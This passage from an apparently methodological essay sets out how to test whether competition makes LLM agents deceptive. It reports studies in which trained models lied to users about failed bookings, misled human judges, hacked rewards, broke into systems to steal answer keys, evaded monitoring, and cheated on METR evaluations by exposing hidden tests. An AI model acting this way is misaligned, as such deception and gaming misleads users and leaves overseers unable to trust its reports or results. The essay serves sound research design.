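Payoff numbers can affect a model's choices, just as wording can. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), multiplying every payoff by the same constant substantially changed cooperation among five commercial models, although the incentives were unchanged. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) compares realistic scenarios with and without stated payoffs. On average across 14 models, stating the payoffs increased self-interested equilibrium choices by 7.7 percentage points and reduced choices that were best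 for the group by 10.6 points. These studies measured cooperation, not honesty, and none of the effects came from training. But they show why researchers who change the payoffs should keep the story, the labels and the size of the numbers as similar as possible.

*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses two prompts that describe the same ten-round prisoner's dilemma with identical payoffs. One names the options "Cooperate" and "Defect", while the other asks the player to cooperate fairly or "Exploit the other person for personal gain". A researcher could write a similar pair for the sales task and combine each prompt with each reward rule.

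| | Neutral prompt | Competitive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent rewards** | The seller writes a pitch and earns a reward for each sale | The prompt tells the seller to beat another seller, but its reward depends only on its own sales |
| **Competitive rewards** | The prompt mentions no other seller, but customers buy from only one | The prompt describes the contest that the rewards create |

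If deception is higher under the competitive prompt even before training, the prompt's description of competition can produce deception on its own. If the prompt is neutral in both arms and deception rises more with competitive rewards than with independent ones, the agent must have responded to the rewards. El and Zou's sales prompt was neutral, so role-playing a competitor is an unlikely explanation for their results.

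A fictional rival provides an even cleaner test of the description. The researcher tells the seller that another company is pitching to the same customers, but the customers read only the seller's pitches. Losing sales to the other company can't cause an increase in deception, because that company doesn't exist. In a long simulation, the seller might notice that its rival never does anything, so the researcher could display sales figures recorded from an arm with a real rival, provided that these figures don't affect the seller's rewards.

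The researcher can also check that the agent has understood the description. To avoid influencing the original run, the researcher can copy the conversation at several points and ask in each copy whether another seller is competing for the same customers. If agents often answer wrongly, a lack of difference between the arms is weak evidence about how they respond to rivals.

### Comparing the changes in each arm

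A language model may deceive more under a competitive prompt even before the experiment's training begins, so arms that use the same model can start with different rates of deception. The researcher therefore needs to measure deception before and after training in every arm.

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a rival | 30% | 42% | +12 points |
| Without a rival | 20% | 27% | +7 points |

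After training, the rates differ by 15 percentage points, but 10 of those were there at the start. The arm with a rival rose by 12 points, but the other arm rose by 7 without one. Subtracting one change from the other gives the difference-in-differences:

(42 − 30) − (27 − 20) = 5 percentage points.

This estimates how much extra deception the agent learnt because of competition. The competitive situation may also have caused the 10-point gap at the start, which the researcher should report separately because training didn't produce it.

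The calculation assumes that the competitive arm would have risen by 7 points without competition, which is doubtful when one arm starts near its maximum. Suppose deception rises from 88% to 94% with a rival and from 50% to 60% without one. The difference-in-differences is −4 points, which suggests that competition reduced learned deception. But the odds of deception (deceptive sessions divided by honest ones) more than doubled in the competitive arm and rose by half in the other, which suggests the opposite. The bidding scenarios in *Evolving Deception* would cause this problem. A better design uses pilot runs to find scenarios in which the untrained model deceives sometimes but not nearly always.

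Testing every trained agent on the same prompts also helps. The untrained model's deception rate is then the same for both arms, so it cancels out of the calculation, leaving only the difference between the trained agents.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) shows how training models in opposite directions can help separate learned deception from existing behaviour, although its customer-service agents had no rival. The researchers first asked each model a neutral question to confirm that it knew what a customer was owed. They then gave it a business reason to deny the claim and counted its lies. Training models towards honesty significantly reduced the deception rate, but none of the rewards that favoured the business significantly increased it. A competitive experiment could use the same knowledge check before and after training, because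 a model that had forgotten the rules might otherwise look as if it had learnt to lie about them.

### Testing trained agents in neutral settings

Some tests should also leave out any hint of a contest, such as a rival, ranking or sales target, and a false answer should gain the agent nothing. If agents trained with a rival still deceive more than agents trained without one, the wording of the test can't explain the difference. If the two groups deceive equally often, those trained with a rival may still have learnt to deceive only when they have one, so the researcher should give both groups the competitive prompt as well.

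He and colleagues test their game-trained players on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has a reason to conceal bad news. This can show whether habits from the games carry over to ordinary work, but a researcher would also need questions that offer no motive to deceive. The tests should also include unfamiliar partners, since a player that has learnt to fool one opponent may not have learnt much about fooling others.

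## Ruling out misspecified rewards and environment exploits

Agents trained with a rival may also become more deceptive because of how the simulation rewards them. The reward may be misspecified, for example if simulated customers preferred pitches that made up details about a product's material. Or the environment may contain an exploit, such as a simulator bug that credits a seller whenever a message contains the words "payment received", even if nobody has paid.

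A misspecified reward or an environment exploit can distort a comparison between arms. If it makes agents deceive in both arms, competition may add little further deception. If it mainly affects the competitive arm, the resulting deception can be mistaken for an effect of competition.

A misspecified reward can be hard to tell from an environment exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a similar distinction, between tampering with a reward and gaming it, "somewhat imprecise", because a reward could in principle penalise every kind of tampering. A practical test is to imagine another programmer rebuilding the simulator from its written rules. If deception would still earn reward in the new version, the rules are at fault; otherwise, the original code is.

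### What makes a reward hackable

Reward hacking happens when an agent earns more of the reward used in training while doing worse by the standard its designer cares about. Skalse and colleagues define formally when a reward allows this. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the training reward, and J₂(π) the average it earns under the true reward, which scores what the designer wants. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

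J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ then raises the training reward and lowers the true reward. In the sales simulation, π might describe the watch case accurately, and π′ might add the claim about silicone.

A reward can be incomplete without being hackable. Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room equally. If the robot earns 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom, a choice of rooms that earns it more is never worth less to the owner. But if it is rewarded only for the attic, it earns more by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Whether a reward is hackable also depends on how much each room is worth. Equal rewards for all three rooms are safe if the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, but not if they are worth 1, 1.5 and 3, because the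 kitchen is then worth more than the other two together. For a seller, the equivalent question is whether the things its reward leaves out, such as a customer's disappointment, can outweigh the things it includes.

Almost every training reward is hackable if the agent can choose from all possible policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only exceptions are rewards that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does and rewards that give every policy the same value. The argument is short if an agent may pick a policy at random at the start and keep it. If two rewards never disagree as described above, and neither values all policies equally, then some policy is best under both and another is worst under both. Mixtures that choose the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise form a scale from worst to best as λ rises from 0 to 1. Any other policy has the same value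 as the mixture with λ = α under the training reward and the mixture with λ = β under the true reward. If α and β differed, the mixture with λ halfway between them would be better than that policy under one reward and worse under the other, which contradicts the assumption. So α and β are always equal, and the two rewards rank all policies the same way.

Finding a hackable reward in a competitive experiment is therefore not very informative, since the matched baseline almost certainly has one too. As Skalse and colleagues point out, a hackable reward is far from a guarantee that an agent will hack it. The researcher needs to know whether the reward favours deception among the policies that training is likely to reach.

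*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that is closer to what an experimenter can measure. It starts from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a substitute reward that correlates with the true one under that policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates the definition in symbols. The substitute is hackable if

J(best policy for the substitute reward) < J(reference policy),

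where J is the average true reward. In a traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes in ordinary driving, but a policy that pursues speed gives people worse commutes than typical human drivers do.

In a deception experiment, the starting model can serve as the reference policy. If training raises customers' approval but leads them to buy products that suit them less well than those the starting model sold them, the agent has hacked the reward in this sense. Researchers can't find the best possible policy for a language model, so they have to use the trained one instead.

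### Approval can teach deception without a rival

Developers have commercial reasons to train a model directly on its users' ratings, which cost nothing to collect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model might learn from this training. Simulated users talked to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and gave it a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the process. No other assistant competed for the users in any of the four kinds of conversation, which were divided into 28 variants.

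In the booking conversations, a user asked for a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly if it mentioned the error. The model learnt to say that the booking had succeeded, or to put users off the trip with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" It had almost never behaved harmfully in such conversations before training, but began to within a few rounds. Users gave their ratings before they could discover the truth, so the model could win approval by lying and wasn't penalised for it.

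In another experiment, a model held therapy-style conversations in which some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful habits. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the model learnt to recognise them and behaved acceptably with everyone else. A model that misled all of these users and nobody else would have an overall deception rate of 2%, which a researcher could easily mistake for variation between runs. Experiments on competition should therefore report results separately for each type of customer.

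One weakness is that Llama-3-8B-Instruct also simulated most of the users, so the model may partly have learnt what appeals to a copy of itself. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because Williams and colleagues found similar increases when they trained models from another family, Gemma 2.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used human judges to test reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) on two tasks. RLHF usually trains a reward model to predict people's judgements, then trains the language model to get high scores from it. In one task, the language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers asked 35 experienced readers to check the answers within three minutes each, and 10 students with programming experience to check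 the programs within ten minutes each. The judges didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, reward from ratings of single answers | Questions, reward from votes between two models | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval, percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judgements that were wrong, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
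| Wrong outputs that judges accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were barely more accurate. The last row includes only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so the increase can't come from a change in how many mistakes it made or which questions it found hard. A few gullible judges can't explain it either, since between 71% and 90% of the judges made more errors with the trained model, depending on the task and reward.

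The model invented evidence both before and after training, but judges found the later inventions more convincing. Counting false statements might have missed this change. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed all the tests the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the judge could easily see that it was wrong.

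One reward was learnt from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to the same prompt. With this reward, judges accepted 23.5 percentage points more of the wrong answers. With a reward learnt from ratings of single answers, the increase was 24.1 points. The two reward models also differed in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contests, but a contest was evidently not necessary for the increase.

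More recent work suggests that reward hacking can affect behaviour well beyond the original task. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 environments from real model development that they knew to be hackable. In later simulations, the model broke into outside systems to steal an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. Its written reasoning expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or score well. Before this training, the model never made an unauthorised attack.

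Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible contributor to recent security incidents involving AI agents. Their comparison with the starting model can't separate the effect of the faulty environments from the effect of a large amount of further training. An arm trained for equally long on repaired versions of the same 80 environments would separate the two effects.

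Their model also appeared well behaved whenever there was no clear grader, so a neutral test could miss what it had learnt. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for models that adapt their behaviour to what they believe a grader rewards, and reports that versions of several leading models saved during training reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. A study of competition should therefore test agents from every arm both with and without a visible score. If agents from every arm deceive only when they can see a score, they may have learnt to seek a high score whether or not they had a rival.

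### Testing the reward before and after training

To test whether the approval reward caused the models to mislead judges, Wen and colleagues trained additional models that earned a reward only if their answer was correct or their program passed every official test. Human judges then checked outputs for 160 of the original 250 questions in each task. The models were correct more often than before training, and the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted rose much less than it had with the approval rewards.

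This is good evidence against the approval rewards, but in the question-answering comparison, the true-outcome reward removed the incentive to persuade along with the incentive to mislead. It depended only on which answer the model chose, and the model's arguments often left judges unsure. A closer control would reward the model when the judge reaches the right answer, so the model would still have a reason to persuade the judge but no reason to mislead them.

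In a sales task, the researcher could ask a customer to decide based on the pitch, then show the same customer the full product description and ask again. The seller would earn a reward if the decision stayed the same, whether or not it was to buy. Honest sellers may earn this reward more easily than they make sales, so the researcher would have to match its average, spread and selection strength to those of the approval reward.

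Researchers can detect many misspecified rewards before training by writing pitches according to a few fixed policies, such as honest, exaggerating and lying, and running them through the scorer. Suppose a sale earns the seller 10, and an honest pitch persuades 50% of customers, an exaggerated one 60% and a lying one 70%. If refunds are available, 40% of the customers who believed exaggerations and 80% of those who believed lies ask for their money back. When a rival exaggerates, the honest pitch wins 20% of customers, the exaggerated one 50% and the lying one 65%.

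| Average reward per customer | Honest | Exaggerating | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival, no refunds | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| No rival, refunds | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Exaggerating rival, refunds | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.3 |

Without refunds, the reward favours lying even when there is no rival. Agents would probably learn to lie in both arms, so the experiment would reveal little about competition. With refunds, honesty earns the most for a lone seller, while exaggeration earns the most against an exaggerating rival. If agents then exaggerate more in the competitive arm, the rival is a good explanation, because its presence changed which pitch earns the most. The researcher should repeat the check with an honest rival, since the result may depend on the rival's behaviour.

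The pitches need to match in length and style so that the scorer doesn't respond to those differences instead of honesty. Wen and colleagues cite a model that produced longer answers of lower quality after being trained on a reward learnt from upvotes on StackExchange, a question-and-answer website.

In a small game, the researcher can also calculate the reward for every policy to check that honesty is optimal when there is no rival, but a language-model simulation has too many policies to list. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some reward ranks them differently from the true reward without reversing the order of any two. A reward can therefore pass a test on three policies and still favour an untested fourth.

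Williams and colleagues tried to stop their booking assistant from lying by using another model to remove problematic conversations from the training data. The assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learnt to discourage people from booking, which the filter often missed. A test limited to honest reports and outright lies would not have detected this strategy.

The check is therefore worth repeating after training, using messages the agent learnt to write. For example, an editor could correct the false claims in a sample of pitches and leave everything else unchanged. If the corrected versions score lower, the reward favours those falsehoods. Comparing the drop with and without a rival would then show whether competition makes the false claims more rewarding.

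Testing the agent on a second, independent audience can show whether it has learnt to exploit one scorer's peculiarities. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model trained with automatic rewards also misled human judges who had no part in its training. If an agent's pitches mislead only the model that scored them in training, they may reveal more about that model's weaknesses than about deception in general.

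Testing an agent with a second audience doesn't show whether the first one caused it to deceive, because the agent has already finished training. The researcher has to train new agents with the second audience, with and without a rival. The audiences should also come from different sources. If the same language model plays both a suspicious customer and a trusting one, the two may share blind spots.

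### When rivals compete for approval

These controls may seem to separate competition from customer approval, which are linked in real markets. Competition affects a shop by making it need the approval of customers who can go elsewhere. Researchers who remove the rival but keep the approval reward, or keep the rival and reward something else, may be studying a market that doesn't exist.

Competition and rewards for approval can occur separately. The booking assistant learnt to lie for approval although it had no competitors, and poker players compete without being rewarded for approval. An experiment can therefore hold the approval reward constant and measure how adding a rival affects deception.

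But that measurement may miss one way competition causes deception. Competing developers may choose to train on approval because it attracts customers. Wen and colleagues note that companies use ratings from Chatbot Arena to evaluate, train and advertise their models. The survey *AI Deception* lists misspecified rewards among the incentives that training creates and environmental pressure among the conditions that trigger deception later, and a competitive market could produce both.

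Suppose models trained on approval deceive in 10% of conversations, models trained on true outcomes deceive in 2%, and adding a rival changes neither rate. If all developers start with true outcomes and competition leads half of them to switch to approval, the average rate of deception rises from 2% to 6%. An experiment with a fixed reward would still show that adding a rival has no effect.

The experiment would correctly show what happens in training but would mislead about the market. Researchers should keep the reward fixed if they want to know how a rival affects a model during training, but they should let the choice of reward change too if they want to know whether a less competitive industry would produce more honest models. A simulation could let developers choose between the two rewards, with and without competitors, but researchers would need evidence about real firms to show that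 those firms choose in the same way.

A rival may make approval more valuable even when the reward is fixed, as the exaggerating rival did in the refund example. No single way of dividing the deception between the reward and the rival is then correct, but a two-by-two experiment can measure how they combine.

### How competition leads agents to exploits

Competition can also lead agents to a loophole they would otherwise never have found. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a game in which simulated hiders and seekers moved around a space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders earned 1 if all of them were hidden and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them, while the seekers earned the opposite. During the first 40% of each game, nobody earned anything and the seekers couldn't move. Agents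 could grab objects and lock them in place, but received no reward for doing so.

After about 25 million games, the hiders learnt to build shelters from boxes. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in using ramps. About 10 million games later, the hiders had learnt to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

Baker and colleagues expected the agents' strategies to stop developing at this point. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had learnt to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. This worked because agents could push themselves forward without touching the ground, and a box they were holding moved with them. The hiders eventually responded by locking every box before building their shelter.

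Box surfing counts as an exploit if the designers didn't intend agents to move while standing on boxes. The movement rule worked as programmed, but the strategy surprised Baker and colleagues. Box surfing didn't deceive anyone, although an agent could learn to fake a payment record through the same kind of search.

In a hide-and-seek simulation, a seeker would have had little reason to look for another way in if the hiders had never learnt to lock away the ramps. An experimental arm without a learning rival might therefore never find an exploit, even though its simulator also allows it. If the exploit involves deception, competition did cause the increase in deception in that simulator, but the result may not hold in one without the bug. It would be misleading to dismiss the exploit as a technical fault or to present it as evidence of how competition affects honesty in general.

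Box surfing appeared about 270 million games after the hiders learned to defend against ramps, so a pilot study of 200 million games would have missed the exploit. Agents also went through fewer stages when Baker and colleagues varied the environment less between games, so agents in two experimental arms with different amounts of variation could find different loopholes.

### Looking for exploits

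Qi and colleagues recommend that AI developers put a lot of effort into attacking their own training environments to find weaknesses. A researcher can automate part of this by training a separate agent to look for loopholes before the main experiment. One way is to write a second program that calculates from the log what each agent should have earned, and pay the loophole-hunting agent

reward from the scorer − reward calculated from the log.

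The agent earns nothing from ordinary sales, because the two amounts cancel out. If the simulator credits it with a payment that nobody made, it earns the difference. The agent should train for at least as long as the agents in the main experiment, sometimes with a rival, since some loopholes may need two agents. The method fails if the log contains the same error as the scorer, so the researcher should also read the transcripts of the agent's highest-scoring games.

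After finding a loophole, the researcher should fix it in every arm and retrain all the agents from scratch, because the old agents may have learnt habits that persist after the fix. If competition increased deception by 12 percentage points before the fix and by 3 points afterwards, most of the original effect probably depended on the loophole. The researcher should then retrain the loophole-hunting agent in the fixed simulator, because closing one loophole may lead agents to another, as filtering did with the booking assistant.

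Any search for bugs will miss some, so a second implementation of the simulator is a useful further check, provided that different programmers write it from the same rules without copying the original code. The researcher then runs the trained agents in it without further training. Deception that relies on a programming error should stop working, while deception that the rules themselves reward should still work.

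An agent may keep trying an exploit that no longer works in the new simulator, so the researcher should record its reward as well as its messages. If the agent still sells products successfully but no longer earns anything from false payment claims, those claims probably relied on a bug. If it also fails at ordinary tasks such as selling, the new simulator may just look too unfamiliar. This check can't detect a misspecified reward, because both simulators follow the same rules.

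Simulators can also leak information. Even when the researcher has closed the official channel, agents might communicate through the timing of their messages, the order of entries in a shared list or an unused field in a form. An agent could then appear to deceive less because it was sending its false signals where the researcher wasn't counting them. The network test for signalling through actions can also check for this, if the network is given everything the receiver gets except the official messages. There is a leak if this network predicts the sender's private information better than a network given only what the receiver is supposed to know.

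If the simulator takes longer to process sellers with a large inventory, a rival may be able to estimate their stock from the delay alone. The researcher can find such accidental leaks by making senders act at random and testing the network again. If it still succeeds, the information comes from the simulator. If it succeeds only with trained senders, they have probably learnt to reveal the information, whether or not anyone intended them to.

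### Deciding in advance how to count exploits

Even after careful testing, agents may find an exploit during the main experiment. The way a researcher treats those runs can determine the result.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model can complete half the time. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task doesn't allow. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it had to pass, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

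| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it published all three estimates and considers none of them a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was not a neutral compromise.

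The same choice can reverse a finding about competition. Suppose there are 20 training runs with a rival and 20 without. Agents find an exploit in 8 of the competitive runs and 2 of the others. They deceive on 50% of occasions in runs where they find one and on 10% in the rest.

| Treatment of runs with an exploit | With a rival | Without a rival | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Included as they are | 26% | 14% | +12 points |
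| Left out | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| Included, with their deception counted as zero | 6% | 9% | −3 points |

A researcher could defend any of these rules after seeing the results. They could argue that the exploits count because they happened, that the runs are invalid because the exploits depended on a bug, or that the exploits fall outside the study because the agents deceived the scorer rather than a customer. Unless the rule is fixed beforehand, the researcher could easily choose the one that gives the expected answer.

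Here too, the main analysis should include every run, because competition may itself lead agents to find the exploit. The researcher should also report how many runs in each arm found an exploit and how much deception targeted the scorer. Rerunning every arm in a repaired simulator can then show how much of the effect remains without the bug.

The rule should define an exploit precisely enough that someone can identify one without knowing which arm a run came from. It should also set how serious a bug must be before the researcher stops the experiment to fix it. METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so any warning against exploits has to be the same in both arms.

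Finally, the researcher should search equally hard for exploits in every arm. Someone who sees a surprising amount of deception in the competitive arm may search those transcripts until they find a bug, while missing similar bugs in the other arm. Reviewing a fixed number of randomly chosen transcripts from each arm avoids this, as does applying every fix to all arms, including those where no agent used the bug.

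## Combining the manipulations in one experiment

A researcher who can switch the rival, the reward, the channel and the agents' view of one another on and off can test these components one at a time. This means removing one from the full competitive setup, measuring how far deception falls, and restoring it before removing the next. The method works if each component adds a fixed amount of deception regardless of which others are present. It misleads when causes reinforce each other, as a rival and a reward for approval may well do.

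### A worked two-by-two

Suppose sellers train under one of two rewards. A seller gets the approval reward whenever a customer buys, and the true-outcome reward only if the customer still agrees with the decision after reading the full product description. Under each reward, some sellers have a rival and others work beside a second seller whose sales don't affect theirs. The lie rates after training are invented.

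| | True-outcome reward | Approval reward | Effect of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | 4% | 22% | +18 points |
| Rival | 10% | 40% | +30 points |
| Effect of the rival | +6 points | +18 points | |

This is a factorial design, which means that it has an arm for every combination of settings. A researcher with only the 4% and 40% arms would see a gap of 36 percentage points and might put it all down to competition. The other two arms make it possible to split the gap:

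36 = 6 (rival alone) + 18 (approval alone) + 12 (interaction).

The interaction is the amount by which approval increases the effect of the rival, (40 − 22) − (10 − 4) = 12.

The estimated effect of each component depends on whether it is removed from the full setup or added to the plainest one. Removing only the rival lowers the deception rate by 18 points, and removing only the approval reward lowers it by 30. These effects total 48 points, more than the 36-point gap between the two setups, because both include the interaction. Adding only the rival to the plainest setup raises the rate by 6 points, and adding only the approval reward raises it by 18, which leaves 12 points of the gap unexplained.

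Causes that can replace each other are even more misleading. If either a rival or an approval reward were enough to bring the deception rate to 40%, removing just one would leave the rate at 40%. The researcher would conclude that neither mattered, although removing both would lower the rate to 4%.

The 12 points can't be attributed to either cause. Competition adds 18 points if developers will keep using approval rewards and 6 if they are about to abandon them. The average of 12 is wrong for both situations, so it makes sense to report both effects.

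The interaction also depends on the scale. Adding the rival multiplies the odds of lying by 2.7 under the true-outcome reward and by 2.4 under approval, so an interaction of 12 percentage points becomes a slight one in the opposite direction when measured in odds. Percentage points are better for working out how many extra lies customers hear. But if the interaction appears on only one scale, it is weak evidence that the two causes work together inside the agent. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results.

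A full factorial design with three factors at two settings each needs 8 arms, and one with five factors needs 32. Researchers often run only half of the combinations, but this can again confuse competition with other causes. Suppose the three factors are a rival, an approval reward and an open channel, and the half-design consists of the arm with all three and the three arms with one each. Suppose also that the rival has no effect, while the approval reward and open channel produce 20 points of lying together and none separately. The two arms with a rival then average 10 points and the two without average 0, so the rival appears to add 10 points when it adds none. Halving a five-factor design is safer, because the 16 remaining arms can separate the effects of single factors and pairs as long as larger combinations add little.

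### Robots that evolved to hide food

Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) ran a factorial experiment on misleading signals, described in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*. They put ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square, with a food source and a poison source. Both sources gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at close range. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost one if it was at the poison. It could also shine a blue light, visible to the others, without penalty. Only eight robots could fit around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

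The robots improved by artificial evolution. Each robot had a 240-bit genome that set the 30 connection strengths in the small neural network controlling its movement and light. The first genomes were random. In each of 500 generations, the researchers tested 100 colonies of ten robots and built the next generation from the genomes of the successful ones, with some recombination and random mutation.

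Floreano and colleagues crossed two factors. The robots in a colony were either genetically identical or unrelated, and the genomes for the next generation came either from the best 20% of individual robots or from the best 20% of colonies. Each of the four combinations had 20 separate populations, plus another 20 in which the blue lights didn't work.

| | Selecting the best individuals | Selecting the best colonies |
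|---|---|---|
| Identical robots | Helpful signals | Helpful signals |
| Unrelated robots | Light mainly away from the food | Helpful signals |

Identical robots under colony selection evolved two kinds of helpful signal. In 12 of the 20 populations, the robots tended to light up near the food and approach blue light. In the other 8, they lit up near the poison, and in 7 of these they avoided blue light.

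Unrelated robots under individual selection behaved differently, tending to light up when far from the food in all 20 populations. In 17 of those populations, robots still approached blue light. According to Mitri's (2015) thesis on the experiments, working lights lowered performance by 4.7% in this combination and raised it by 7.1% to 16.7% in the other three.

An experimenter who changed one factor at a time would have missed this pattern. If they had started with identical robots and colony selection, they would have seen helpful signals after either change and might have concluded that neither factor mattered. If they had started with unrelated robots and individual selection, the unhelpful lights would have disappeared after either change, and they might have attributed the whole effect to each factor.

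The payoffs explain the pattern. A robot that loses its place at the food to an identical copy loses little in evolutionary terms, because the copy carries the same genome. A robot under colony selection also loses little, as long as its colony eats as much as before. Only unrelated robots under individual selection gain at the expense of the robots around them. High relatedness and colony selection may therefore be two ways of removing a single cause, competition within the colony, rather than separate causes that reinforce each other. Robots had company, limited room at the food and a working light in all four combinations, so these conditions weren't enough to produce the unhelpful signals.

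The populations without lights were a necessary control, because the four combinations of relatedness and selection level didn't produce equally good foragers. Even without lights, identical robots under colony selection performed best and unrelated robots under colony selection performed worst. Floreano and colleagues could account for this by comparing each combination with its own version without lights.

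It is less clear that any robot deceived another. Floreano and colleagues called the strategy deceptive and suggested how it arose. Early robots shone blue light at random, but they gathered at the food, so there was more light there. Robots then evolved to approach blue light, and shining it elsewhere kept competitors away from the food.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested part of this explanation by making robots shine blue light at random half of the time. The light came to indicate where the food was, and the robots evolved to approach it. When the researchers let the use of the light evolve too, the information it carried peaked at generation 16 and then fell sharply, as robots evolved to go dark near the food. The information never fell to zero, though. In the last ten generations,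 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half of the time. The researchers' explanation is that as the light became less informative, robots responded to it only weakly, so shining it near the food attracted few competitors and there was less benefit in hiding.

In the thesis, Mitri concludes that the robots concealed information but did not evolve to deceive each other. This seems the better description, because the light still weakly indicated where the food was. But it doesn't easily explain the 4.7% loss, because robots that merely hid the food should have done no worse than robots without lights. Some may have followed lights that were not near food, or the extra visual input may have made good foraging harder to evolve. The experiment is strong evidence that competition makes signals less informative, but weaker evidence that it creates false beliefs.

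*Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2010) later tested intermediate levels of relatedness, much as payoff mixing tests intermediate levels of conflict. The experiment used groups of eight robots, individual selection and five levels of relatedness, with 30 populations at each level. As relatedness rose, the blue light became a more reliable guide to the food (a correlation of 0.58) and the robots performed better (0.64). Among robots that couldn't see blue light, relatedness had no significant correlation with performance, which suggests that the improvement came from the signals. Relatedness also had no significant relationship with the total amount of signalling, so counting signals would not have revealed the change in their reliability.

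### Counting training runs instead of messages

Each population in the 2007 experiment contained 1,000 robots, but Floreano and colleagues averaged each population's performance over the last 50 generations and compared 20 of these averages with 20 others. They were right to treat each population as a single data point, because robots in the same population share a history and aren't independent evidence.

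In *Historical contingency affects signaling strategies and competitive abilities in evolving populations*, Wischmann, Floreano and Keller evolved 20 populations of cooperative foraging robots under identical conditions. Eleven populations used one colour to mark food, while nine also used a second colour where there was no food. Two of these populations picked at random would have a 52% chance of having different signalling systems. With only one run per arm, a researcher could easily mistake such a chance difference for an effect of competition.

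The same reasoning applies to trained language models, because all messages from one model depend on a single training run. Two sellers that train in the same market influence each other, so they also count as one run.

Suppose each arm has five runs, the researcher scores 10,000 messages per run, and about 10% of them are lies. If the messages were independent, the standard error of the difference between two arms would be about 0.2 percentage points. A 6-point gap would then look overwhelming. But if lie rates in identical runs have a standard deviation of 8 points, the real standard error is

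8 × √(2 ÷ 5) = 5.1 points,

and the gap is only slightly larger than one standard error.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect, the variation between runs and how much risk of error the researcher accepts. Conventional choices are a 5% chance of reporting an effect that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does, which statisticians call 80% power. To detect a 6-point effect, each arm needs about

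n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 8² ÷ 6² ≈ 28 runs.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and the 2 from the fact that results vary in both arms. Detecting an 18-point effect takes four or five runs per arm. Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed, so detecting a 3-point effect would take about 112 per arm.

An interaction is harder to detect because it combines four uncertain averages, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4. The 12-point interaction in the sales example needs about 14 runs in each of the four arms, while a 6-point interaction would need 56.

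Scoring more messages can't make up for a shortage of runs. With 200 messages per run, sampling error raises the standard deviation only from 8 points to about 8.3, and the required number of runs per arm from 28 to 30. Beyond a few hundred messages per run, money is better spent on training more runs. At the speed of El and Zou's runs, four arms of 28 would take between 112 and 224 hours on one graphics processor, or perhaps twice that if each run trained two separate sellers. Many university groups could afford that, although runs with larger models would cost far more.

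The figure of 8 points is a guess until someone has repeated the training. A pilot can provide an estimate, but with only three or four runs it may be badly wrong, so it is sensible to plan for somewhat more variation than estimated.

### Choices that can bias the comparison

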